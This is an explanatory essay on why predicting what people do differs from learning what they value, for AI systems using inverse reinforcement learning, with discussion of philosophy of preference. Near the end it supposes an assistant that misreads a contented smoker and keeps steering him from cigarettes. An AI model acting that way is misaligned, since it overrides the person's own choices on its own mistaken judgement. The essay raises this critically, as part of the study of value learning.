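# Predicting what people will do and learning what they value: why the two goals differ for AI systems

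## Two questions about the same behaviour

Predicting what a person will do and learning what they value are different tasks, though an AI system may attempt both with the same data. Suppose a log shows that someone smoked on nine of the ten occasions when they had a cigarette within reach. A sensible forecast is a 90% chance that they will smoke on the next such occasion. An observer could also use the log to try to infer what the smoker values, but the same record could come from someone who enjoys smoking and wants to continue or from someone who would be glad to quit. A shopkeeper deciding how many packets to stock needs only the forecast, but an assistant that is supposed to look after the smoker's interests needs to know whether they want to quit.

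A *policy* is a complete description of what a person would do in each situation. For example, the smoker's policy contains the entry "cigarette within reach: smoke with probability 0.9". A *reward function* uses numbers to represent how much a person values each outcome or action, where "value" could have any of its several meanings. A *behavioural model* is an assumption about how a person's values and beliefs produce their choices. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this a "planner", a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and that contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, works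 in the opposite direction, inferring a reward function from observed actions, given a behavioural model.

### Scoring a forecast

The standard way to test a forecasting model is to fit it to part of the record and compare its probabilities with what happened in the rest. The crudest measure is accuracy, the share of occasions on which the option the model rated more likely happened. Suppose the smoker again smokes on nine of the next ten occasions. A model that puts the chance at 90% and one that puts it at 99% both predict smoking every time, so both are right nine times in ten. The log score distinguishes them. It is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The 90% forecast scores −0.33, while the 99% forecast scores −0.47 because the log score penalises its one miss more heavily. A coin-toss forecast scores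 −0.69.

Inferred values can't be checked directly, because human values are "never directly observed", as Steinhardt and Evans put it in an essay on IRL for the AI Alignment Forum. There is no held-out data on the smoker's true values to test the inference against. A good log score is evidence for a theory about someone's values, but the theory predicts choices only through a behavioural model, and if that model is wrong, the score may favour the wrong theory.

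Researchers get round this by simulating people whose values they already know. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and drew a random reward for each state. They then simulated two kinds of imperfect agent on these problems. One had almost finished learning the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered the rewards much more accurately than the earlier algorithm they compared it with. They could measure this only because they had set the true rewards themselves, which no one can do for a real person.

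### The softmax rule and what a 90% choice rate reveals

Ramachandran and Amir's method treats each observed action as evidence about the reward function and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Here P(R) is the prior, or how plausible the reward function R was before anyone looked at the log. Each later factor is the probability that a person with reward function R would take action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. The behavioural model must supply these probabilities. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the factors also assumes that the person's policy stays the same, so what they did on Monday does not affect how they choose on Tuesday.

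Most IRL work fills in those factors with the *softmax* rule or a close relative. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it under its other name, Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β Q(s, a′)) over every available action a′

Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than immediate ones. The positive number β measures how consistently the person chooses the best option. When β is near zero, they pick almost at random, and as β grows, they take the best option nearly every time. In between, they make mistakes, but they make those that lose little reward more often than those that lose a lot. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026)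 describes this rule as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that trains AI assistants on people's comparisons of different outputs. It adds that standard approaches treat β as a fixed number.

With only two options the rule simplifies. Write Δ for the value of smoking minus the value of abstaining. Then

P(smoke) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βΔ)), and so βΔ = ln(P(smoke) ÷ P(abstain)).

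For the smoker the right-hand side is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The choice rate therefore fixes the product of consistency and value difference, and fixes neither of them separately:

| | Consistency β | Value difference Δ | β × Δ | Forecast of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent chooser | 10 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Erratic chooser | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 90% |

The erratic chooser cares twenty times as much about smoking as the consistent one, and the two forecasts are identical.

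Bayes' rule does not help us distinguish the erratic chooser from the consistent one, because both hypotheses give the same probability to what the person does on each occasion. Even after a thousand occasions, the odds between them are the same as the prior odds. The rule does work for other comparisons, such as between the erratic chooser and someone who is indifferent to smoking and so smokes half the time. Smoking on nine of ten occasions is about 40 times as probable for the erratic chooser, so if the two hypotheses start at even odds, the probability that the person is an erratic chooser rises from 50% to about 98%.

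Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, prove the same thing for two-player games. Multiplying all the rewards and the noise level (the inverse of β) by the same positive number does not change the players' behaviour, so a careful player with little at stake looks just like a careless player with a lot at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann noticed the trade-off in earlier experiments that tried to infer simulated agents' tastes in restaurants, where an agent that chose very noisily resembled one with little preference among the restaurants.

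To tell the two people apart by raising the price of cigarettes, the observer would have to know how much the price rise matters to each of them. If it takes one unit off the value of smoking for both, the consistent chooser almost stops smoking (a chance below one in a thousand), while the erratic chooser still smokes about 85% of the time. But if the price rise matters twenty times as much to the erratic chooser, as smoking itself does, they almost stop too, and the observer still can't tell them apart.

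Researchers therefore fix the scale by assumption. Virk and colleagues assume they know the overall size of the reward parameters. They show that a wrong guess does limited damage, because they still estimate the parameters' relative importance correctly. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tailor generative models to individual users from choices between pairs of outputs. They require the weights on the qualities a user might care about to add up to one.

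Shen and colleagues also ran two kinds of test. In one, they used simulations that followed their own choice rule and prior, so they could compare the inferred weights (divided by the noise level) with the true ones. Intervals designed to contain the truth 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. To test the tailored models, they had language models play users from written descriptions and counted how often each user preferred the tailored output to the output of an untailored mixture. Excluding ties, the tailored model won 91.7% of comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for short stories. Anyone could run this preference test on real people, since it only requires counting choices. The check on the weights needs a simulated user with known weights, and it assumes that people choose by the softmax rule.

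This is a strong assumption in the smoker's case. Because β is positive, the rule implies that anyone who smokes more often than not values smoking above abstaining. No values of β and Δ describe a person who smokes nine times in ten but would rather not. The analyst introduced this link between frequency and value by choosing the behavioural model, and the log provides no evidence for it. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorems show that the difficulty extends well beyond the choice of scale.

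### Where the two goals come from

Economists faced the problem first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they once largely agreed that people seek pleasure and that preferring one thing to another just means getting more pleasure from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should settle for ranking options. Economists in the early 1930s still thought of preferences as mental states. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. *Revealed preference* now means preference as identified from choices alone.

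If preference is simply choice, the two questions about the smoker become one. Preferring to smoke then means only that the person smokes nine times in ten, and a perfect forecast leaves nothing more to learn. Samuelson's idea was very influential, but economists have mostly not followed him that far, and he may have changed his mind himself. Most now treat a preference as a mental ranking that shows up imperfectly in choices, so forecasting what the smoker will do is again different from learning what the smoker values.

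IRL takes this later view, since it treats the reward function as a hidden cause of behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defined the task in 1998 as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in various circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms, for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills from an expert's example and to discover what a natural system is optimising. The second aim is close to the economists' question, but AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that work on eliciting preferences usually deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences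 of them. For example, a smoker who walks to a shop in the rain for cigarettes may hate every step, but someone who analysed each step as a separate decision would wrongly conclude that the smoker likes walking in the rain.

Ng and Russell also found that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. They used a rule of thumb to choose among these, favouring reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir gave a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same behaviour, and they argued for keeping a probability distribution over all the candidates instead of choosing one.

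Russell later made this kind of inference central to a proposal for safe AI. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles, which he repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argues that a machine unsure of its true objective will be more deferential and easier to control than one with a fixed goal. In 2022 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reported in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that many people working on AI alignment considered IRL the most promising way forward. She had doubts, and one of the obstacles she listed was that people, like the smoker, often behave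 in ways that contradict their values.

### When a system needs a reward function

A system that only forecasts or imitates can learn how actions depend on situations directly from the log, without inferring a reward function. It can predict a 90% chance that the person will smoke without modelling why. Some imitation methods do infer a reward function, because it can make the imitation more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Skalse and Abate observe that it is then not fundamentally important whether the inferred preferences match the person's true ones, as long as they help the imitation. The match does matter when the purpose is to understand the person.

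Helping someone seems to require more than predicting what they will do. Suppose the smoker walks to the same corner shop every evening, and the shop closes down. An assistant that copied the old routine would send them to a closed shop. An assistant with a reward function could make a new plan, suggesting another shop if the smoker values the cigarettes or a more pleasant route if they value the walk. Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in an environment, such as more randomness in the outcomes of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies and may need only to be extended to cover the new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine meant to do better than humans at a task cannot simply copy them.

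A policy, by definition, covers the closed shop, but no log contains a whole policy. Even a whole policy would describe what the smoker would do, not what an assistant should do for them. Steinhardt and Evans stress that people and AI systems face very different tasks and have different actions open to them. An assistant can order a delivery, book a doctor's appointment or leave the subject alone, and the smoker's behaviour contains no example of an assistant doing any of these well. But the assistant could apply a ranking of outcomes to its own options. It could do so without being certain of the ranking, because Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the candidate reward functions.

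Unfortunately, the ambiguity matters in exactly these cases. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard behavioural models, having several reward functions that fit the same policy is harmless if the system uses its inferred reward in the environment where it learned it. They find no such guarantee for a new environment. While the corner shop stays open, a person would make the same trip whether they loved cigarettes or evening walks, so we can't tell from the log which they love.

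## What it means to value something

Suppose the assistant did find out that the smoker makes the evening trip for the cigarettes and not for the walk. Saying that the smoker "loves cigarettes" could still mean that they crave them, enjoy them, or think smoking is worth its downsides. Whoever builds a reward function has to decide which of these its numbers represent.

### Five things people call preference

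A person *chooses* something when they take it from the options they believe they have. People often choose things they dread. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo gives the example of someone who goes to the dentist while loathing the thought of it.

A person *feels drawn to* whatever attracts them or holds their attention, whether or not they act on it. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He may never do it, and he sees nothing good in his opponent's suffering.

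A person *enjoys* something when it gives them pleasure while they have it. Someone may enjoy a party they had hoped to miss, and a smoker may long for the first cigarette of the day and then find it tastes foul.

A person *endorses on reflection* what they approve of after informed and unhurried thought. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter to him. But he doesn't automatically think of them when he makes plans with other people, so he has trained himself to stop and consider them before he commits. He endorses giving her feelings weight, although he feels no immediate urge to do so.

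What is *good for* a person is what makes their own life go better. This differs from what they endorse whenever they knowingly make a sacrifice. Fanciullo points out that someone can prefer, without being irrational, to suffer a harm so that another person doesn't have to. They endorse the choice even though it leaves them worse off. Something can also be good for a person who doesn't endorse it, as when a vaccination benefits a baby who is too young to endorse anything.

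Some philosophers define a good life as one in which the person's preferences are satisfied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people defend this view for every preference a person happens to have, though a number of authors defend refined versions. Anyone who does so still has to account for people who choose to accept harm to themselves.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known account of how someone can act on a desire and also reject it comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt defines a *first-order desire* as a desire to do something or not to do it. He uses *will* to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a second-order desire for a particular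 first-order desire to be the one that moves the person to act.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a physician who treats people addicted to narcotics and thinks he would treat them better if he knew what their craving felt like. The physician therefore wants to want the drug. But he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't, even if he felt the craving. He has a second-order desire to feel the craving but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to determine what he does.

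Frankfurt then describes three addicts. They share the same physiological condition, and none of them can resist the drug.

| | First-order desires | Second-order volition | Has the will they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | To take the drug, and to refrain | That the desire to refrain should win | No |
| Wanton addict | To take the drug, and perhaps also to refrain | None | The question does not arise |
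| Willing addict | To take the drug | That the desire to take it should win | Yes |

The wanton addict may be intelligent and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

All three addicts will take the drug at the next opportunity, so the correct forecast is the same for each. Other behaviour could tell some of them apart. The unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to stop, so a record of clinic visits and thrown-away supplies would point to him. The willing addict's attitude is harder to detect, because he would need to act on it only if his addiction weakened.

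Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, and he was careful not to equate second-order volitions with values. A second-order volition, he notes, is an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference, and someone may form one capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. For example, a smoker who wants to quit this week because a colleague has just quit has a second-order volition that might not last the week. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, note that Frankfurt later argued against using his account to explain what valuing is. The philosopher David Lewis, however, identified valuing something with desiring to desire it in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). That view needs at least some qualification, since Frankfurt's physician desires to desire the drug but doesn't value taking it.

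### Watson's objection

Watson thinks the important difference is between kinds of motivation, and that levels of desire are secondary. "What I most want" can mean what I want most strongly or what I value most, and Watson holds that these have partly separate sources. He explains this with the table decision theorists use to assign each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. On his view, however strong the squash player's urge to hurt his opponent, his table contains no positive number for doing so, not even a small one that larger numbers outweigh.

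He makes the same point with two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, and he counts the sex he forgoes as a real loss. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing. They behave the same way and feel similar urges, but only the first values what he gives up.

Watson calls the considerations that lead a person to judge what they should do, all things considered, their *valuational system*. The considerations that actually move them to act form their *motivational system*. The two overlap a great deal, because someone who was never at all inclined to act on a supposed value would not really hold it. When the two differ, people do things they don't think are worth doing. On this account, a person's values are the principles and aims they would put forward, when calm and honest with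 themselves, as defining a good and defensible life.

By that definition, neither what someone says in the moment nor what they feel guilty about is a reliable guide to what they value. A craving can temporarily change someone's judgement, so that they sincerely say a cigarette is worth it, although they would have denied this an hour earlier and will deny it again an hour later. Watson describes someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. The aversion is left over from their upbringing and conflicts with their judgement. Watson also concedes that valuing is hard to define in terms of behaviour, since valuing a thing and merely desiring it both dispose a person to try to get it.

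Watson objects to Frankfurt that a second-order volition is just one more desire, so adding it to an inner conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". A smoker might want the urge to smoke to lose but also, out of rebelliousness, want it to win. Both wishes are second-order, so their order can't determine which one represents what the smoker really wants. We could ask which wish the smoker wants to prevail, but the answer would be a third-order desire, and the same question would arise about it. A person might also not care which of their second-order desires wins, and would then be a wanton one level up.

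Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He argued in 1971 that when someone commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question remains. Watson replies that this either stops the regress arbitrarily or concedes that commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, makes a desire someone's own. If commitment is enough, people can commit directly to a course of action. He thinks they usually ask what is most worth doing rather than which of their desires they would like to act on.

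Frankfurt accepted that a desire gets no authority merely from being of a higher order, and Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, follows his later attempts to explain where the authority comes from. Frankfurt first appealed to decisions, which he compared to checking a sum. Someone who adopts the answer without reservation expects any further check to agree, so it isn't arbitrary for them to stop checking. But people can be unhappy with their own decisions, and Frankfurt later required that the person be satisfied with the endorsing desire, meaning that they have no interest in changing it. Rostbøll objects that this comes very close to Frankfurt's own description of the wanton, and that we need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

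A smoker might be content to smoke after thinking it through, might never have considered the question, or might have tried to quit six times and given up. Frankfurt (2005) writes in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* that we can accept a desire as our own in "weary resignation" as well as with approval. So the smoker who has given up trying to quit may identify with the desire to smoke without endorsing it, and a system meant to learn what people endorse has to find out more than which desires they have come to accept.

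Frankfurt and Watson also agree that a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to satisfy it. Many philosophers hold that any desire gives at least a weak reason. Frankfurt says that it gives the person "a problem", which is whether to accept the desire and give it a place among their priorities or to reject it and give it none. His example is a father's sudden desire, out of nowhere, to kill a son he loves very much. The desire is real, but the father has no reason at all to act on it. If this is right, an analyst makes a mistake by writing a reward function that turns the strength of every urge into a positive amount of reward, even if larger rewards always outweigh those assigned to bad urges.

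A desire can belong in a description of a person even if she rejects it. Sayre-McCord and Smith give the example of an alcoholic who sincerely wants not to be moved by her desire to drink. That desire may still be central to who she is, and they think it would be disingenuous of her to disown it. They suggest that the attitudes that belong to a person, in this descriptive sense, are those that remain stable through new experience and reflection. A good model of the alcoholic's character would therefore include her desire to drink, but including it wouldn't establish whether she approves of it.

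### The case for reading preferences from choices

Economists who define preference by choice know that people have cravings and regrets, but they have reasons for leaving these out. Anyone can observe a choice, whereas people can say they want to quit smoking without acting on it. Deferring to choices also restrains officials, and perhaps software designers, who might otherwise claim to know what people really want. Fanciullo adds that the approach gives economists robust predictions about how a policy will affect people's welfare, although he suspects this is the only good reason for it.

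The approach is also testable, because choices can refute the hypothesis that a person is acting on a single stable ranking. Under Samuelson's consistency condition, now called the weak axiom, a person who picks one option over another must never pick the second when the first is also available. Someone who takes an apple when offered an apple or a banana, but takes the banana when offered an apple, a banana or a cake, has violated it.

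The claim that choices reveal preferences is often combined with a second claim, that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. Someone could accept the first as a definition and reject the second. "Preference" would then be a technical term for a pattern in choices, though philosophers still disagree about whether economists use the word this way or in its ordinary mental sense. On the technical reading, revealed preference theory isn't mistaken about the unwilling addict, because it makes no claim about what he values.

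Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that even economists need more than the technical notion of preference, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a smoker switches to "light" cigarettes in the false belief that they are less harmful. The till receipts show a preference for light cigarettes, but the smoker prefers the taste of ordinary ones and would switch back if they learned the truth. A defender could reply that the smoker prefers *cigarettes they believe to be safer*. This is surely correct, but it describes the options in terms of a belief, and the definition was supposed to avoid mental states.

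People also have preferences that no choice could reveal directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions preferences among the outcomes of a lottery. I may care which ticket wins, but I can't choose the winner.

In Hausman's own view, a preference is a *total comparative evaluation*. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, and total because it takes into account everything that matters to the person. Fanciullo illustrates totality with Hausman's example of Jill, who has promised her husband to stay sober and drinks water with dinner. We could say that Jill prefers wine but keeps her promise. That preference would cover most of what matters to her but not the promise, which competes with it. A total preference takes the promise into account too, so in Hausman's sense Jill prefers water.

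### Two senses, and what they leave out

Fanciullo agrees that Hausman has found two senses of the word, but he finds "what matters" too vague to explain them. He traces the difference to two kinds of desire, which he takes from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. A person has a *genuine* desire for something when it attracts or excites them. They have a merely *behavioural* desire when they are only disposed to get it, as with the visit to the dentist. A person's genuine preferences depend only on their genuine desires and aversions, while their behavioural preferences depend on all of their desires and aversions. Jill genuinely prefers wine and behaviourally prefers water.

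He argues that one of these senses is closely connected with choice and the other with welfare, and that economists have gone wrong by expecting a single notion to cover both. The debate has been so hard to settle because the evidence that people choose what they prefer concerns behavioural preference, while the idea that getting what they prefer is good for them is plausible only for genuine preference.

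These two senses of preference don't fully describe the unwilling smoker. The smoker behaviourally prefers to smoke, because all their motives together lead them to smoke. They may also genuinely prefer it, because a craving attracts them and holds their attention. Neither sense accounts for the fact that, on reflection, they would rather not. Hausman's total evaluation might account for it, depending on how we read him. If the evaluation is a judgement about what is best, the smoker may rank abstaining first and smoke anyway. If it is whatever balance of motives wins in the end, smoking ranks first, and the evaluation doesn't show that the smoker's conduct conflicts with their judgement. We still need Watson's distinction to mark that conflict.

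### Preferences made on the spot

All these accounts assume that people have fairly settled attitudes that an observer can discover, but some well-known psychology experiments cast doubt on this. Starting in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with roughly equal average value, such as a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $90. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win, but when asked to price each bet, they often put a higher price on the other one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

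A common explanation is that a question about dollars makes people start from the dollar prize, while a choice makes the odds more prominent. Slovic concluded more broadly that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the way the question is asked affects the result. An analyst who applied the softmax rule to the choices would conclude that the safer bet has the higher value, while one who used the prices would conclude the opposite. More answers of either kind would make each analyst more confident without resolving their disagreement.

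Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a related argument in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They criticize a popular way of reconciling welfare economics with findings like these, which assumes that people have latent preferences they would act on if they reasoned perfectly, and that biases distort these preferences when people choose. The economist's job is then to remove the distortions. Infante and colleagues object that this approach imagines a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no one has shown that such an agent exists. For example, a cafeteria customer might pick cake or fruit depending on which comes first in the display. Even with perfect logic, memory and self-control, the customer could not work out which to want. They might simply want whatever catches their eye, and that is not an error for an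 economist to remove.

Fanciullo also worries that a person's perfectly rational self might have interests very different from the person's own, so satisfying that self's preferences could leave the person indifferent or even upset.

Fanciullo's argument that desires are more basic than preferences is a good reply to Slovic's conclusion. I can want a glass of cold water and also want to catch my flight without preferring one to the other, because I have never had to compare them. If I then learn that fetching the water will make me miss the plane, I immediately construct a preference from desires I already had. Preferences could hardly work any other way. Fanciullo cites the philosopher John Pollock's calculation that a mind storing every pairwise preference separately would need to hold more facts than there are particles in the universe, whereas about 600 basic facts about desires could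 replace them. Three hundred yes-or-no features of a situation can combine in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. But if the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts, someone needs only 600 values to evaluate them all, one for the presence of each feature and one for its absence.

This reply supports the view that people have stable desires, but their ranking of the options may still change with the question. Someone facing the two bets wants both a likely win and a big one, whichever question they hear. The question seems to change how much weight each desire gets. When the options are as closely balanced as Lichtenstein and Slovic made them, a small change in the weights is enough to reverse the answer. The same change would not make anyone prefer a 10% chance of $10 to a 90% chance of $90, because the second bet offers a win that is both likelier and bigger.

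I think Infante and colleagues are right that we shouldn't assume a complete and consistent set of preferences underneath people's errors. But we can recognise some mistakes without that assumption. The smoker who bought light cigarettes had a false belief, and would say so on learning the facts. The unwilling addict tells us that he is doing what he doesn't want to do. The cafeteria customer is different because they have no complaint about either lunch.

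### Conduct without a utility function

A more radical proposal does not treat preferences as fundamental. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model a person as something like a language model trained on their culture. The person acts by completing a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The theory includes no step in which the person assigns a value to each outcome and looks for the highest.

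In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. This brings up relevant memories, such as that she is hungry and likes to eat apples. The observation and memories form a prompt that ends with the question of what Alice does next. A trained network completes the prompt, most likely with Alice eating the apple, and the whole episode is stored in memory. If she had also remembered that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she would probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and come up in many more situations. She doesn't need a memory to avoid eating a plate, because the network has already learned what plates are for.

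In this account, careful calculation is another learned habit. People can learn to list their options, work out the consequences and pick the option with the highest expected value, and they do this where their community regards it as appropriate. Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives affect behaviour, but they claim that pattern completion explains the same facts about social norms as rational-choice theories, and more simply, because the modeller doesn't have to specify people's tastes in advance.

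Whether this is simpler is debatable. They are right that choosing a utility function by hand is often arbitrary, but the alternative starts from a network that has already learned a great deal about human culture. More importantly here, the theory still includes likings, even though it has no utility function. One of Alice's memories reads "Alice likes to eat apples", and that sentence influences what she does. Someone could also read it to learn what she likes.

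The theory is also an account of what produces conduct, so it addresses the question about prediction. Even if it predicted conduct perfectly, Watson's question would remain open. The person who recoils from divorce because of their upbringing is doing exactly what someone like them does in that situation, yet they have concluded that there is nothing to be said for recoiling. Leibo and colleagues could reply that this conclusion is itself a completed pattern, which the person reached by following their community's standards for what counts as a good reason. That may well be true, and it would explain where reflective endorsement comes from, but it would not show that endorsement always agrees with behaviour.

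This theory suggests that reflection might not always lead a person to the same conclusion. Most people have several roles, such as parent, colleague and friend, and on this theory the situation affects which one they act in. A smoker who thinks about cigarettes as a parent may reach a different conclusion than they would as a member of a band.

### When values are only partly settled

Watson had already allowed that a person's standpoint need not be completely determinate and may contain conflicts that nothing can resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways in which someone's preferences can be incomplete. Sometimes more thought or information would fill the gap in exactly one way. Sometimes the gap could be filled in several ways, and nothing about the person yet determines which. Sometimes it can't be filled at all, because the person has no common measure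 for the things in question. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

A single reward function can't represent such a person, since any two numbers are either equal or unequal. A set of rankings can. Take all the rankings that fit a person's considered judgements, and say that they definitely value one thing above another when every ranking in the set agrees. Suppose that the smoker, after long thought, is sure that smoking every day is the worst of three options but can't decide between quitting completely and smoking only at parties. Two rankings remain:

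quit > parties only > every day

parties only > quit > every day

There is no fact about whether this smoker values quitting above smoking only at parties, so no method of inference could discover one. But they rank daily smoking below both, and they smoke every day. Their behaviour conflicts with what they endorse as definitely as it would if they had an opinion about everything. One such conflict between a person's settled judgement and their behaviour is enough to make predicting what they will do different from learning what they value.

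In other cases, no ranking can fit all of a person's comparisons. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an implanted pain device that has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one step, which he barely notices, in return for $10,000, and he may never turn it down. Each step looks worth taking, but at the top he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero. No utility function fits all of these preferences, because it would have to score each setting higher than the one before and the last setting lower than the first. A smoker who reasons that one more cigarette makes no difference is in much the same position. An observer who saw only the man's weekly decisions would see him choose to go on a thousand times and would have no evidence that he would rather never have started, even though that may be the preference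 he is most sure of.

Asking a smoker what he values would be better than watching what he does, but if his values really are unsettled, the question can influence what he comes to value. If a friend asks whether he would miss cigarettes at parties, he may settle on smoking only at parties. If the friend instead asks whether he could really stop at one cigarette, he might settle on quitting.

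## Why accurate prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans argued that predicting human actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning human values. If a smoker's answers depend on how a friend puts the question, an observer may prefer to watch what he does. But however many situations the observer saw, they could predict the smoker's every choice and still be wrong about what he values. They could also know what he values and still predict his choices badly.

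### Bob and the treatment he would refuse

Their example of why accurate prediction is not sufficient is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about what smoking does to his health, or he may think he will go back to cigarettes whatever happens.

The treatment matters because it looks like the obvious test. Frankfurt's unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to stop, so we would expect him to accept a cure that always works. When Bob turns it down, it is natural to infer that he wants to smoke. Steinhardt and Evans think this inference is unsafe, and their argument has four premises:

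1. Bob would smoke in a wide range of situations, including one in which the treatment exists.
2. The theory that Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour accurately across those situations.
3. The theory that Bob does not value smoking, but smokes because he is addicted and sees no point in trying to stop, predicts the same behaviour.
4. If two theories predict the same behaviour, accurate prediction alone can't show which of them is true.

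It follows that an observer could predict Bob's behaviour perfectly and be wrong about his values.

Premise 1 just describes Bob, premise 2 follows from it, and premise 4 is hard to deny. Premise 3 is more open to dispute because it requires a sense of "value", such as reflective endorsement, in which people can act against their values for years. If valuing something means being disposed to choose it, then Bob does value smoking and merely believes that he doesn't, so there is only one theory and the argument fails.

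Anyone who defines value by choice has to accept that an AI system could serve Bob's values by promoting his smoking. Steinhardt and Evans say we would expect a system assisting Bob to avoid promoting the habit, for example by not offering him cigarettes at random moments. They say this would not be paternalism, because the system would be acting on Bob's own values rather than someone else's. I think that is right as long as the system has understood Bob correctly. If it mistook a contented smoker for an unwilling one and kept steering him away from cigarettes, it would be imposing values on him, and his smoking would not reveal the mistake.

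### Would more situations expose the error?

One could also accept that there are two theories about Bob but deny that they make the same predictions in every situation. Suppose he refuses the treatment because he is sure he would relapse. He might change his mind if he met fifty former smokers who had taken it and never relapsed. If he refused because he valued smoking, he would keep smoking after meeting them. An observer who saw how he responded could therefore tell the two theories apart.

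This is a good reply when a false belief is what keeps Bob smoking. But the observer has to know which situation to look at and decide what it shows. Suppose they see Bob in 1,000 situations chosen at random, and only one includes the fifty former smokers. He accepts the treatment in that one and smokes in the other 999, so the theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior correctly 99.9% of the time. The observer could conclude that the meeting corrected a mistake and that Bob had wanted to quit all along, or that fifty enthusiastic people had pushed him into something he didn't want. Both explanations fit all 1,000 situations.

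To choose between them, the observer needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about which choices count as mistakes. In this case, they might assume that Bob chooses better when he knows how well the treatment works. Most people would agree, but behaviour alone cannot establish this or any other normative assumption.

Steinhardt and Evans go further and say that standard IRL algorithms would miss someone's true values even with data from an infinite series of random counterfactual situations. They think people choose between theories about Bob using their own experience of addiction and their insight into what others care about, knowledge that is hard to write into a model as formal assumptions. They argue for this from the example and do not prove it, though Armstrong and Mindermann state a related claim precisely in their theorems.

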